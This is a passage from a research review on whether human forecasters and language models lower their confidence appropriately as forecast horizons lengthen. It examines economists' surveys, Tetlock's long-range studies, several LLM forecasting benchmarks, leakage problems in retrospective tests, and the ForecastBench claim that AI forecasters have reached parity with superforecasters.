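The project did measure how accuracy changed with distance. The same forum discussion quotes Muehlhauser's summary of an unpublished report on the project's second to fourth years. The report uses AUC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Both groups were almost always right just before the close.

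AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. A forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that does not has a perfect AUC, and so does one who says 99% and 1%. The results therefore show that superforecasters still know something useful a year ahead, but not whether they are appropriately confident.

### Economists' ranges for growth and inflation

Researchers can directly compare forecasters' stated uncertainty with their actual errors at each horizon using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. Respondents receive a list of ranges for a quantity such as inflation and give the probability that the outcome will fall in each. Researchers can use this set of probabilities, called a density forecast, to estimate the variance each respondent expects.

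*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, examines surveys from 1982 to 2022. It divides each forecaster's squared error by the variance the forecaster stated, a ratio that should average one if forecasters are well calibrated. For both output growth and inflation, the ratio averaged between two and four at horizons of one to two years, which means the forecasters were overconfident. If errors follow a normal distribution, 90% intervals from forecasters this overconfident contain only 59% to 76% of outcomes. At horizons of less than four quarters, the ratio was below one, so the forecasters were underconfident.

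The estimates for long horizons are imprecise. Overconfidence about output growth is statistically clear only at seven and eight quarters, and for inflation the error bands include 1 at every horizon. The overall pattern remains when the pandemic years are excluded, but the degree of overconfidence depends on the period, especially for inflation.

Clements (2012), in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in surveys from 1981 to 2010. He suggests that forecasters overlook how quickly uncertainty about annual growth should shrink. Growth from one calendar year to the next depends on seven quarterly growth rates, with weights of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1, 3/4, 2/4 and 1/4. If the quarterly rates are independent and equally variable, the variance of the forecast is proportional to the sum of the squared weights on the quarters still unknown. This sum falls from 2.75 two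 years ahead to 1.875 at four quarters, 0.875 at three and 0.0625 at one, so the standard deviation should fall to 83%, 56% and 15% of its two-year level.

The errors of the average forecast shrank by roughly this much. Their standard deviation one quarter ahead was 18% of that two years ahead for output growth, and 25% for inflation. Stated uncertainty shrank much less. For inflation one quarter ahead, it was about two and a half times as large as these errors justified, and intervals meant to contain the outcome 50% of the time did so 90% of the time.

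These economists adjust their confidence for distance, but not enough. A single calibration figure for all eight horizons would partly hide this. A language model whose two-year ranges were wide enough would be better calibrated at that horizon than this panel.

Clements found little evidence at any horizon that more confident forecasters were more accurate. Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022) used a different method and more recent data in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*. They also found no relationship between stated uncertainty and accuracy for output growth almost two years ahead, either across forecasters or over time, but the two came to match one-to-one as the horizon shortened. Huang et al. find that forecasters of the euro area's growth, inflation and unemployment are overconfident at both short and long horizons, so underconfidence at short horizons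 is not universal.

### Forecasts about three years ahead

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. They covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

The AI results surprised both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they gave the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

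| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One event with a stated chance of 2.3% does not prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because such events should happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the outcomes were closely related, because faster general progress in AI made all of them more likely. However closely related they were, the implied chance of all four happening could not be higher than 2.3%.

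Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over the 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual superforecasters and experts, however, did no better than two simple rules: assuming no change and assuming that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly.

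The institute scored the 38 questions together, so these results do not show whether participants became less confident as they forecast further ahead. Participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, which is a reason to be careful about using short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. More questions will settle in 2030, making it possible to compare accuracy at about three years with accuracy at about eight.

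### Forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead

Before the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a study called Expert Political Judgment, in which specialists forecast world politics, mostly one to five years ahead. Tetlock published the results in 2005. Muehlhauser found that the specialists' accuracy declined towards chance, but by less than he had expected from the claim, which people sometimes cite the study to support, that expert accuracy falls to chance within five years.

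The study also included a few questions about the next 25 years, which could not be scored until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, another 34 people did the same for a similar list and answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. In the table, the bias is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, and the baseline is the score of someone who knew that share in advance and gave it as every forecast.

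| Questions | Horizon | Events that happened | Bias (percentage points) | Brier score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | +2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | +6 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | −3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | −1 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | −3 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

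On average, forecasters raised their probabilities by about the right amount as the period grew longer. They could still partly tell likely events from unlikely ones at 25 years, since they beat the baseline on both topics. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did best on the nuclear questions, with a score of 0.05 at 25 years, but specialists in border disputes were no more accurate than anyone else on the border questions.

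This is encouraging but weak evidence. Three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) account for all the nuclear events. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of success, and participants spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, rounding anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero, so we can learn little from the data about how people adjust small probabilities.

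Tetlock and colleagues also tested whether forecasters took proper account of the length of the period. If the risk is constant, someone who gives an event a 20% chance within five years should give it 36% within ten years and 67% within 25. Forecasters raised their answers by an average of 4 percentage points between five and ten years and 8 points between ten and 25. But most of those who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their answers by less than a constant risk implies. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people stay too close to their first answer. The proliferation specialists came closest to the constant-risk figures.

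The smaller increases may not have been a mistake. Borders changed in 10% of cases within five years and 23% within 25 years, whereas a constant risk would have led to changes in 41% within 25 years. As the previous section explained, the share can rise more slowly than a constant risk implies when some cases are much riskier than others.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat. The proliferation specialists gave average answers of 5% for 10 years, 11% for 25, 29% for 50 and 40% for 100. These answers are close to a constant risk of 5% per decade, which implies 12%, 23% and 40% for the longer periods. The other participants gave 13% for 10 years but only 42% for 100, whereas a constant risk of 13% per decade implies 75% for 100 years.

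Some of that difference could come from averaging the answers of people who disagreed. If half the group said 0% for the first decade and half said 26%, the average would be 13%, but compounding each person's answer would give an average of only 48% for the century. Consistent probabilities can still be wrong, and the questions about 50 and 100 years will not resolve until 2047 and 2097.

### Where the human standard is weak

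There is little other evidence for horizons of ten years or more. Muehlhauser searched for records of long-range forecasts and commissioned a study of them, but found it difficult to learn much from either. Many forecasts were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise, but the data needed to check them were missing or contradictory. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to be accurate.

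Few of the forecasters had stated probabilities, so it is impossible to tell whether they were overconfident. There was also rarely a simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy.

None of these studies reports superforecasters' calibration separately at each horizon. The Good Judgment Project's results by distance measure only how well they ranked events, and the persuasion tournament's results pool questions with different horizons. The evidence that people lower their confidence by about the right amount comes from the Metaculus crowd, and most of those forecasts looked less than a year ahead. Matching skilled people is therefore a reasonable standard for a model on questions a few months away. At two years, a model that matches the economists could be just as overconfident as they are, and at ten years or more there is too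 little human data to provide a reliable standard.

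## Retrospective tests on questions already settled

Most retrospective tests of recent language models cover forecasts less than six months ahead, which is also where the human record is strongest. Models that gave ranges in these tests were clearly overconfident, while the results for yes/no questions vary from test to test. Only one test compares horizons, and it uses 60 questions, forecast up to 60 days ahead.

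### Ranges for 1,000 quantities

Qin and Andriushchenko built QuantSightBench from 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. An automated system wrote the questions from news articles, and the questions were settled between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before giving the lower and upper bounds of a 90% interval. The training data for all 11 models ended before September 2025.

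None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 61.5%. If errors followed a normal distribution, Gemini's intervals would have needed to be about 31% wider to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's about 89% wider. Changing the prompt or the amount of reasoning moved coverage by up to about seven points and left it well short of the target. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, so later ones may come closer.

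The economists in the previous section were underconfident when forecasting less than a year ahead, whereas these models were overconfident less than half as far ahead, even though the questions from the news were about far less regular quantities than growth and inflation.

Coverage doesn't show how badly the intervals missed. For that, Qin and Andriushchenko used the interval score from the first section, applied to logarithms. When the outcome is above the upper bound, the score is

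log interval score = log(upper ÷ lower) + 20 × log(outcome ÷ upper)

and the penalty for an outcome below the lower bound works the same way. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives an interval of 80 to 125. If the outcome is 100, the score is 0.45 (using natural logarithms), and if the outcome is 200, it is 9.8. An interval of 80 million to 125 million with an outcome of 200 million also scores 9.8, because only the ratios matter.

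GPT-5.4's average score was 7.32. If its upper bounds were typically four times its lower bounds, the width accounts for only about 1.4 of this, and the outcomes outside its intervals must have differed from the nearest bound by an average factor of about 3.3. A few very large errors, such as answers in the wrong units, could produce an average this high. GPT-5.1 scored clearly better than GPT-5.4 despite slightly lower coverage (74.6%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide intervals that covered only 68% of outcomes.

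Coverage was much worse for large quantities. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half. Small counts are easier, since an interval from 3 to 6 includes four of the ten whole numbers from 1 to 10. Grouping questions by their true answers also exaggerates the gap somewhat, because surprisingly high outcomes end up in the top group. If questions about distant events tend to involve larger quantities, this difference alone could make coverage appear to fall as models forecast further ahead.

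All the models gave wider intervals, relative to the true value, on questions where their best guess was further off, but the strength of this relationship varied considerably. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, because Qin and Andriushchenko took the middle of the interval as the best guess and divided both its error and the interval's width by the true value. If a model answers two questions with the same interval, 100 to 300, and the true values are 200 and 20, the relative widths are 1 and 10 and the relative errors are 0 and 9. The relative width rises with the relative error even though the model gave the same interval both times.

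Coverage by number of search rounds is better evidence that models did not adjust enough. Coverage was about 86% when a model searched for one round and 65% when it searched for five. Models probably searched longer on harder questions, but they did not widen their intervals enough to compensate.

Qin and Andriushchenko don't break down their results by horizon. Gemini's 79% could be the same at every horizon, or it could average 90% on the nearer half of the questions and 68% on the further half. The benchmark is large enough for such a breakdown. If the questions are spread evenly over the five months, each month has about 200, and its score would have a standard error of about three percentage points. A fall from 85% in the first month to 70% in the last would be easy to detect.

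The horizon is also unclear for some questions. One published example is how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide by 2035, which governments settled in November 2024. Another is how many deaths had been confirmed by October 2025 in the Air India crash of June 2025. A model that finds the right article can justifiably give a very narrow interval for either question, but we learn little about its forecasting from that.

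### A comparison at 7, 30 and 60 days

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, compare two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast. In the usual method, which this section calls a direct forecast, the model reads everything in one prompt and states its answer. LEAP, short for likelihood elicitation and aggregation for probabilistic forecasting, never asks the model for a forecast. It works in four steps:

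1. The model, or a record of past values, supplies a starting probability for each possible answer before the model sees any evidence.
2. The model reads each piece of evidence in isolation and judges how strongly it supports or opposes each answer.
3. A program groups evidence that comes from the same source and keeps one item from each group.
4. The program combines the starting probabilities with the judgments using Bayes' rule, multiplying each answer's probability by how likely the evidence would be if that answer were true.

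For example, the program may treat strong support as evidence that is 85% likely to appear if an answer is right and 15% likely if it is wrong. Starting from 50%, one item of strong support raises the probability to 85%, and two independent items raise it to 97%. If both items repeat the same news report, 97% is too high, so the program groups them. Without the grouping, LEAP's expected calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.158.

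Chen and colleagues tested the effect of forecasting further ahead on 60 questions with one small model, GPT-5.4-mini. Across all the questions, direct forecasts had an expected calibration error of 0.184, about twice LEAP's. They also grouped the questions by horizon, at 7, 30 and 60 days. LEAP's advantage on a composite accuracy score grew from 6.8 points at 7 days to 11.9 at 60, and the difference in overconfidence between the two methods grew from 13.3 points to 23.3. Chen and colleagues conclude that as evidence becomes more indirect, direct forecasts still strongly favor one answer, while LEAP's forecasts become more cautious.

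The published differences support only part of this conclusion. The measure of overconfidence cannot be negative, so the 23.3-point difference at 60 days means that direct forecasts were overconfident by at least that much. But they may not have become more overconfident at longer horizons. The difference would grow as reported if the overconfidence of direct forecasts rose from 28 points to 38 while LEAP's stayed at 15, or if the overconfidence of direct forecasts stayed at 32 points while LEAP's fell from 19 to 9. To tell these cases apart, we would need each method's confidence and accuracy at each horizon.

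The sample is also very small. If the 60 questions were split equally, each horizon would have 20, so a single answer would change the measured accuracy by five points. Many of the questions may not be forecasts. Of the 347 questions in the full benchmark, 157 come from FutureX, a forecasting test, and the other 190 come from GAIA and BrowseComp, which test how well models find existing facts. In one question, the model has to identify a cathedral from clues about its history. The direct method gave 85% to the wrong cathedral, which is clearly overconfident but unrelated to forecasting. If the 60 questions have the same mix as the full benchmark, only about 27 are forecasts.

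It is also unclear why LEAP would become more cautious with distance. The width of its numerical forecasts depends on the age of the evidence, but not on the time left until the outcome. In one example, LEAP forecasts the highest price of Apple's shares on a given day. It starts from the previous day's high of $250.74, with a standard deviation of $7.52, or 3% of the price. After the program adds the evidence, the 80% interval runs from about $243 to $257, compared with $245.50 to $253.50 for the direct forecast. The actual price, $249.41, was inside both.

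A standard deviation of 3% is wide for one day. But a share that moves by 1.5% a day has a standard deviation of nearly 10% after 60 days, or about 42 trading days. If LEAP also used 3% at that distance, its starting range would be far too narrow. Any extra caution therefore probably comes from weaker evidence about distant events rather than from allowing more time for things to change.

### Probabilities for prediction-market questions

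Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 yes/no questions from Kalshi, a regulated U.S. prediction market. The questions settled over 46 days starting in October 2025, after every model's stated training cutoff, and the models had no search tool. Nel reports expected calibration errors from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

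Most of that difference probably comes from a misunderstanding of the answer format. Models had to answer yes or no and then give the probability of "yes", from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but put the probability of "yes" below 50% only once. It was almost certainly reporting confidence in its own answer, so a confident and correct "no" counted as a large error. Other models made the same mistake less often, and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction.

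The table therefore uses Nel's figures for confidence in whichever answer the model favoured, which are the same under either reading.

| Model | "No" answers | Probability of "yes" below 50% | Average confidence | Accuracy | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
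| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |

All five models were still overconfident, by 4 to 16 points on average. Forecasts with more than 90% confidence were wrong between one time in seven and one time in three, when they should have been wrong less than one time in ten. GPT-5.2 was about as overconfident as Qwen3-235B, so its calibration error of 0.395 is not good evidence that its longer reasoning did harm.

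Nel does not break down the results by horizon, and the outcomes span only 46 days, which leaves little room for such a breakdown. However, the models' training data ended at very different times. Claude Opus 4.5's ran to April 2025, while GPT-5.2's and DeepSeek-V3.2's ran to October. The model with the earliest cutoff was the least overconfident on average, but with only five models from different companies, this could easily have nothing to do with how far ahead they were forecasting.

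Li and colleagues tested six models without search tools on a much larger set, 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that settled after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" every time would have scored 0.216. The larger of two Qwen models did about as well as this constant forecast, and the smaller one did worse. The Qwen models' training data ended around October 2023, so they were forecasting events at least 20 months later. They were also weaker models to begin with, so it is impossible to say how much the distance mattered.

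Li and colleagues come closest to a breakdown by time when they compare questions that settled before 2025 with those that settled after June 2025. For Claude Opus, resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034 on the later questions, so its forecasts separated likely from unlikely events less well. Reliability improved from 0.023 to 0.012, which means the typical calibration gap shrank from 15 points to 11. A forecaster that knew less and lowered its confidence accordingly would show this pattern. But the margins of error for reliability overlap, and the two periods contain different questions. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not separate events a few weeks after the training cutoff from those many months after it.

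### Agents searching a frozen copy of the web

Models forecast better when they can search for information, but an ordinary web search in a retrospective test may return the answer. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* by saving about 10,000 web pages for each question when it was written. Their benchmark has 1,417 yes/no questions from October 2025 that settled by the end of December. Four models searched the saved pages and then gave a probability for each question.

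The table shows their Brier scores and two of the three parts described in the first section. The typical gap is the square root of reliability. It measures how far the stated probabilities were from how often the events happened.

| Model | Brier score | Reliability | Typical gap | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 7 points | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 11 points | 0.067 |
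| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 10 points | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 5 points | 0.039 |

These models were fairly well calibrated on yes/no questions. Grok was the best calibrated, but it was the least accurate because its forecasts separated likely from unlikely events least well. Good calibration on yes/no questions doesn't guarantee good ranges. In QuantSightBench, the 90% ranges from two of these models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, covered less than 80% of outcomes.

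All the questions come from one period of two and a half months, and Liptay and colleagues report no results by horizon. But they publish an example in which the length of the period affected a model's forecast. The question was whether Nigeria's union of university lecturers would begin a national strike lasting at least a week between 15 October and 31 December. A two-week warning strike had begun on 13 October, too early to count. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a new strike a 72% chance, partly because the window was "a very long period that provides multiple opportunities for escalation".

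A longer window gives an event more chances to happen, as in the hazard-rate model, but it also gives the two sides longer to reach an agreement, after which a strike is much less likely. Liptay and colleagues' stronger forecasting system put the chance of a strike at only 30%, based on progress in the talks, the union's habit of allowing the government several weeks after a warning strike, and the Christmas closure of universities. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement on 23 December. One outcome can't show that 72% was wrong, but experienced human forecasters who reviewed the case judged that the model had treated a bargaining threat as a commitment.

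None of these tests has a model forecast the same event from several points in time. The closest substitute is to study how models revise their forecasts, because a forecaster who does not react properly to news cannot have the right confidence throughout. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares models' revisions with those of human forecasters. The models often revised their forecasts in a different direction from people and were less well calibrated, whether the researchers used stated or token probabilities. Models trained to reason did better than their base versions.

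### Why leakage hides the effect of distance

Leakage can make a model look justifiably confident about distant events because leaked information, unlike real foresight, doesn't help less as the horizon grows. Suppose a model's training data end in January 2026, and a researcher asks it about a vote held in November 2025. The researcher tells the model to answer as if the date were October 2025, then October 2024, then October 2022, so the nominal horizon grows from one month to about three years. But the training data may contain the result in every case, and anything the model remembers about it is equally useful at each horizon.

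Remembered answers can hide a model's complete failure to lower its confidence at longer horizons. Suppose a model always gives 90% to the outcome it favours. Without remembering any answers, it would be right 60% of the time at three years, so it is overconfident by 30 points. If it remembers the answers to three quarters of the questions, it gets all of those right, plus 60% of the rest. Its accuracy is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 90%, and it appears perfectly calibrated. If it remembers half the answers, it is right 80% of the time, and the test shows only 10 of the 30 points of overconfidence.

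Telling the model to ignore what it knows is not a reliable solution. Li and colleagues cite *Simulated ignorance fails*, by Zehan Li and others, which found that models told to forget later events do not behave like models that never learned about them. Testing only on events after the training cutoff is safer, but Paleka and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on published cutoff dates, because a model may know about events after its published date.

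Search tools can also reveal the outcome to a model. A researcher can limit a search to pages dated before the forecast, but a page may keep its original date after someone updates it with the result. The search engine may rank old pages by what later turned out to be important, which gives the model a hint even if no page contains the answer. Paleka and colleagues therefore consider date-restricted search unreliable. Chen and colleagues checked the date of every page their models retrieved, looked for wording that gave away the outcome, and found no leaks. Such checks can miss a subtle hint. Liptay and colleagues instead use saved pages, which cannot change after the question is written.

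The choice of questions can also leak information, because someone who writes questions from later news articles knows which events became important. A model asked about the damage from a particular storm can infer that the storm did damage, even if the supposed forecast date is before the storm formed. The question leaks more information when the forecast date is earlier.

Saved pages cannot prevent leakage from the model's own training. Liptay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025 when answering their questions. They limited their main comparison to models with earlier cutoffs. Li and colleagues counted every question that settled after June 2025 as new to all the Claude models. By their own estimates, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has training data up to January 2026, and 488 of the 1,152 questions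 counted as new to it had settled before then.

That overlap does not seem to have helped much. Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the same questions, and none of the Claude models did better on questions from before 2025 than on later ones. A model may therefore fail to recall an answer that was in its training data when asked for a probability.

Memory may matter more for well-known events. Li and colleagues divided the questions into three groups by the amount of money traded. On questions that settled before 2025, Sonnet 4.5's Brier score was 0.026 better in the most traded group than in the least traded one, but on the later questions it was 0.019 worse. People probably ask about elections and wars years in advance more often than about minor events, so leakage could be greatest on the questions with the longest horizons.

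Test questions must settle after a model's training data end, because otherwise the data may contain the answers. This limits QuantSightBench to forecasts about five months ahead and the frozen-web benchmark to about two and a half months.

### Models whose training data are old

Older models allow tests over longer forecasting distances. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested 13 models on settled questions from Metaculus. The training data of the oldest models, two versions of GPT-2, end in December 2017, and some of the questions settled seven years later. If distance makes forecasting harder, these models should do worse on questions from 2024 than on those from 2018.

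Yuan and colleagues found no such decline. The smaller GPT-2 averaged 0.42 on yes/no questions from after December 2017 and 0.37 on those from after December 2023 (lower scores are better). The larger version averaged 0.45 and 0.42. Yuan and colleagues suggest that forecasting depends more on reasoning under uncertainty than on recent knowledge.

A simpler explanation is that these models had no forecasting skill to lose. Answering 50% to every question would have scored at most 0.25 on this measure, and all 13 models scored worse. The largest had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models.

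The measure is also unsuitable for testing whether confidence falls with distance. Yuan and colleagues call it a modified Brier score, because it compares the model's confidence with a target based on the Metaculus community's forecast instead of with the outcome. If the community gave the correct answer a probability of P, the target is

target = 1 / (1 + exp(−log₂(2P)))

The target confidence is 50% when the community's forecast, P, is 50%, and 73% when P is 99%. This target is the same whether a model forecasts one month or seven years ahead, because P comes from just before the question settles, when people often know the answer. On questions where the community was nearly certain, a model that always reports 73% confidence scores almost perfectly, while one that sensibly lowers its confidence to 55% for distant events scores worse.

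Questions about when an event will happen have a different problem. Yuan and colleagues convert the error in days into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is worst. A forecast that is off by 100 days already scores 0.987, almost as bad as one that is off by three years. Nearly all the models scored close to 1.

A more capable model trained only on text from before an early date could provide a much better test. If its training data ended in 1990, researchers could ask about events in every year since then and measure calibration at horizons of up to 35 years without waiting. They would have to keep out later text, such as a new introduction to an old book, and choose questions that someone in 1990 might have asked. The model would also have to be good enough to state sensible probabilities. When Yuan and colleagues asked their models for probabilities, most gave too few usable numbers or inconsistent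 ones, so the published scores use token probabilities instead.

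## Live tests on questions still open

Live tests avoid leakage, and in 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters in these tests. But most of the forecasts scored so far were for events no more than a few months away, and the headline results don't show whether the systems were less confident about more distant events.

### One question, eight dates

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live test better suited to studying forecast distance than any test in the previous section. Forecasters receive a new set of yes/no questions every two weeks (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). A program writes the "dataset questions" from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of protests. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters give eight probabilities for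 each dataset question, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years ahead. The "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters give a single probability for each.

Asking the same question about several dates avoids most of the differences in topic that make near and far questions hard to compare. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples such as whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a world record and whether expected inflation will have risen since the day of the forecast. But the right probability for such questions doesn't always move towards 50% as the date moves further away. The table shows the right probabilities for three of them under simple assumptions: the record has a 10% chance of falling each year, the price is a random walk without a trend, and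 the share index gains 7% a year on average with a standard deviation of 16%.

| Question | 7 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the record still stand? | 99.8% | 90% | 35% |
| Has the price risen? | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has the share index risen? | 52% | 67% | 92% |

As the horizon lengthens, a good forecaster becomes less certain about the record and more certain about the index, and has no opinion about the price at any horizon. Average confidence across such questions could therefore rise or fall with the horizon, depending on the mix.

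### The human forecasts from 2024

The human benchmark dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered 200 of the questions over nine days. Each first worked alone on 20 questions. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. Karger and colleagues took the median answer to each question and pooled the results for forecasts 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096, compared with 0.121 for members of the public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model had seen the crowd's forecast for each market question. The best score for a model without this help was 0.136.

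Part of the market score measured agreement with the crowd rather than accuracy, because ForecastBench scores each forecast on an unsettled market question by its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. Someone who says 30% when the crowd also says 30% scores a perfect 0, although a calibrated forecaster who says 30% should expect a score of 0.21 once the answer is known. Questions with distant deadlines are scored this way the longest. A forecaster who agrees with the crowd gets an excellent provisional score on them even if both are badly overconfident.

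### Likely parity in July 2026

Later models did not answer the same questions as the 2024 superforecasters, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. For a dataset question, a statistical model treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's general inaccuracy and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from everyone's results. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and projected that models would catch up around November 2026. They noted that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. The comparison relied entirely on older models that shared questions with each.

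The gap between AI systems and superforecasters likely closed a little early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with a search for recent information. Its p-value was 0.41, so a difference as large as the measured one would be common between equally accurate forecasters. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, but failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

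Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgment, because dataset questions reward looking up large amounts of data, which suits language models.

The finding covers a narrower range of distances than the eight dates suggest. Dominus (2026), who independently analyzed the benchmark's public data in *The Copier Line*, lists Cassi's entry as "Cassi-2026-05-10" and dates the superforecasters' forecasts to 21 July 2024. If Cassi's entry made its first forecasts on the date in its name, the two sets of dataset forecasts come due as follows.

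| Horizon | Superforecasters | Cassi's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 28 July 2024 | 17 May 2026 |
| 30 days | 20 August 2024 | 9 June 2026 |
| 90 days | 19 October 2024 | 8 August 2026 |
| 180 days | 17 January 2025 | 6 November 2026 |
| 1 year | 21 July 2025 | 10 May 2027 |
| 3 years | 21 July 2027 | 9 May 2029 |
| 5 years | 20 July 2029 | 9 May 2031 |
| 10 years | 19 July 2034 | 7 May 2036 |

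When the institute announced its finding on 16 July 2026, only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts from Cassi's entry could have come due. The market questions that had settled had also done so in less than ten weeks. The date in the entry's name is probably right, because the entry first overtook the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June, exactly 50 days after that date, and new entries wait 50 days before they appear on the main leaderboard.

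The institute also has a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions, where 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters. Systems typically join it about ten days after their first forecasts, when only the 7-day forecasts have come due.

Adjusting for difficulty doesn't solve this problem, because the statistical model assumes that one forecaster's advantage over another is the same on every question. Suppose a system matches the superforecasters at 30 days but is 0.04 worse at a year because it doesn't lower its confidence. The leaderboard would show the two as equal until the one-year forecasts came due, and the gap would then appear gradually. No forecast on a dataset question, by a human or a machine, can be scored at a horizon longer than one year until July 2027.

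### The dispute over the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, rejects the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares steadily improving AI systems with a single "frozen" set of human forecasts from 2024. It also argues that superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, whereas in 2024 they worked largely alone and with little updating. In saying that they worked largely alone, *Not So Fast* overlooks the group stage that Karger and colleagues describe. Its point about updating is a fair description of how superforecasters work, but it matters less for the question of distance. A one-year forecast revised six months later becomes a six-month forecast, so researchers who study the effect of distance need to fix the date of each forecast anyway.

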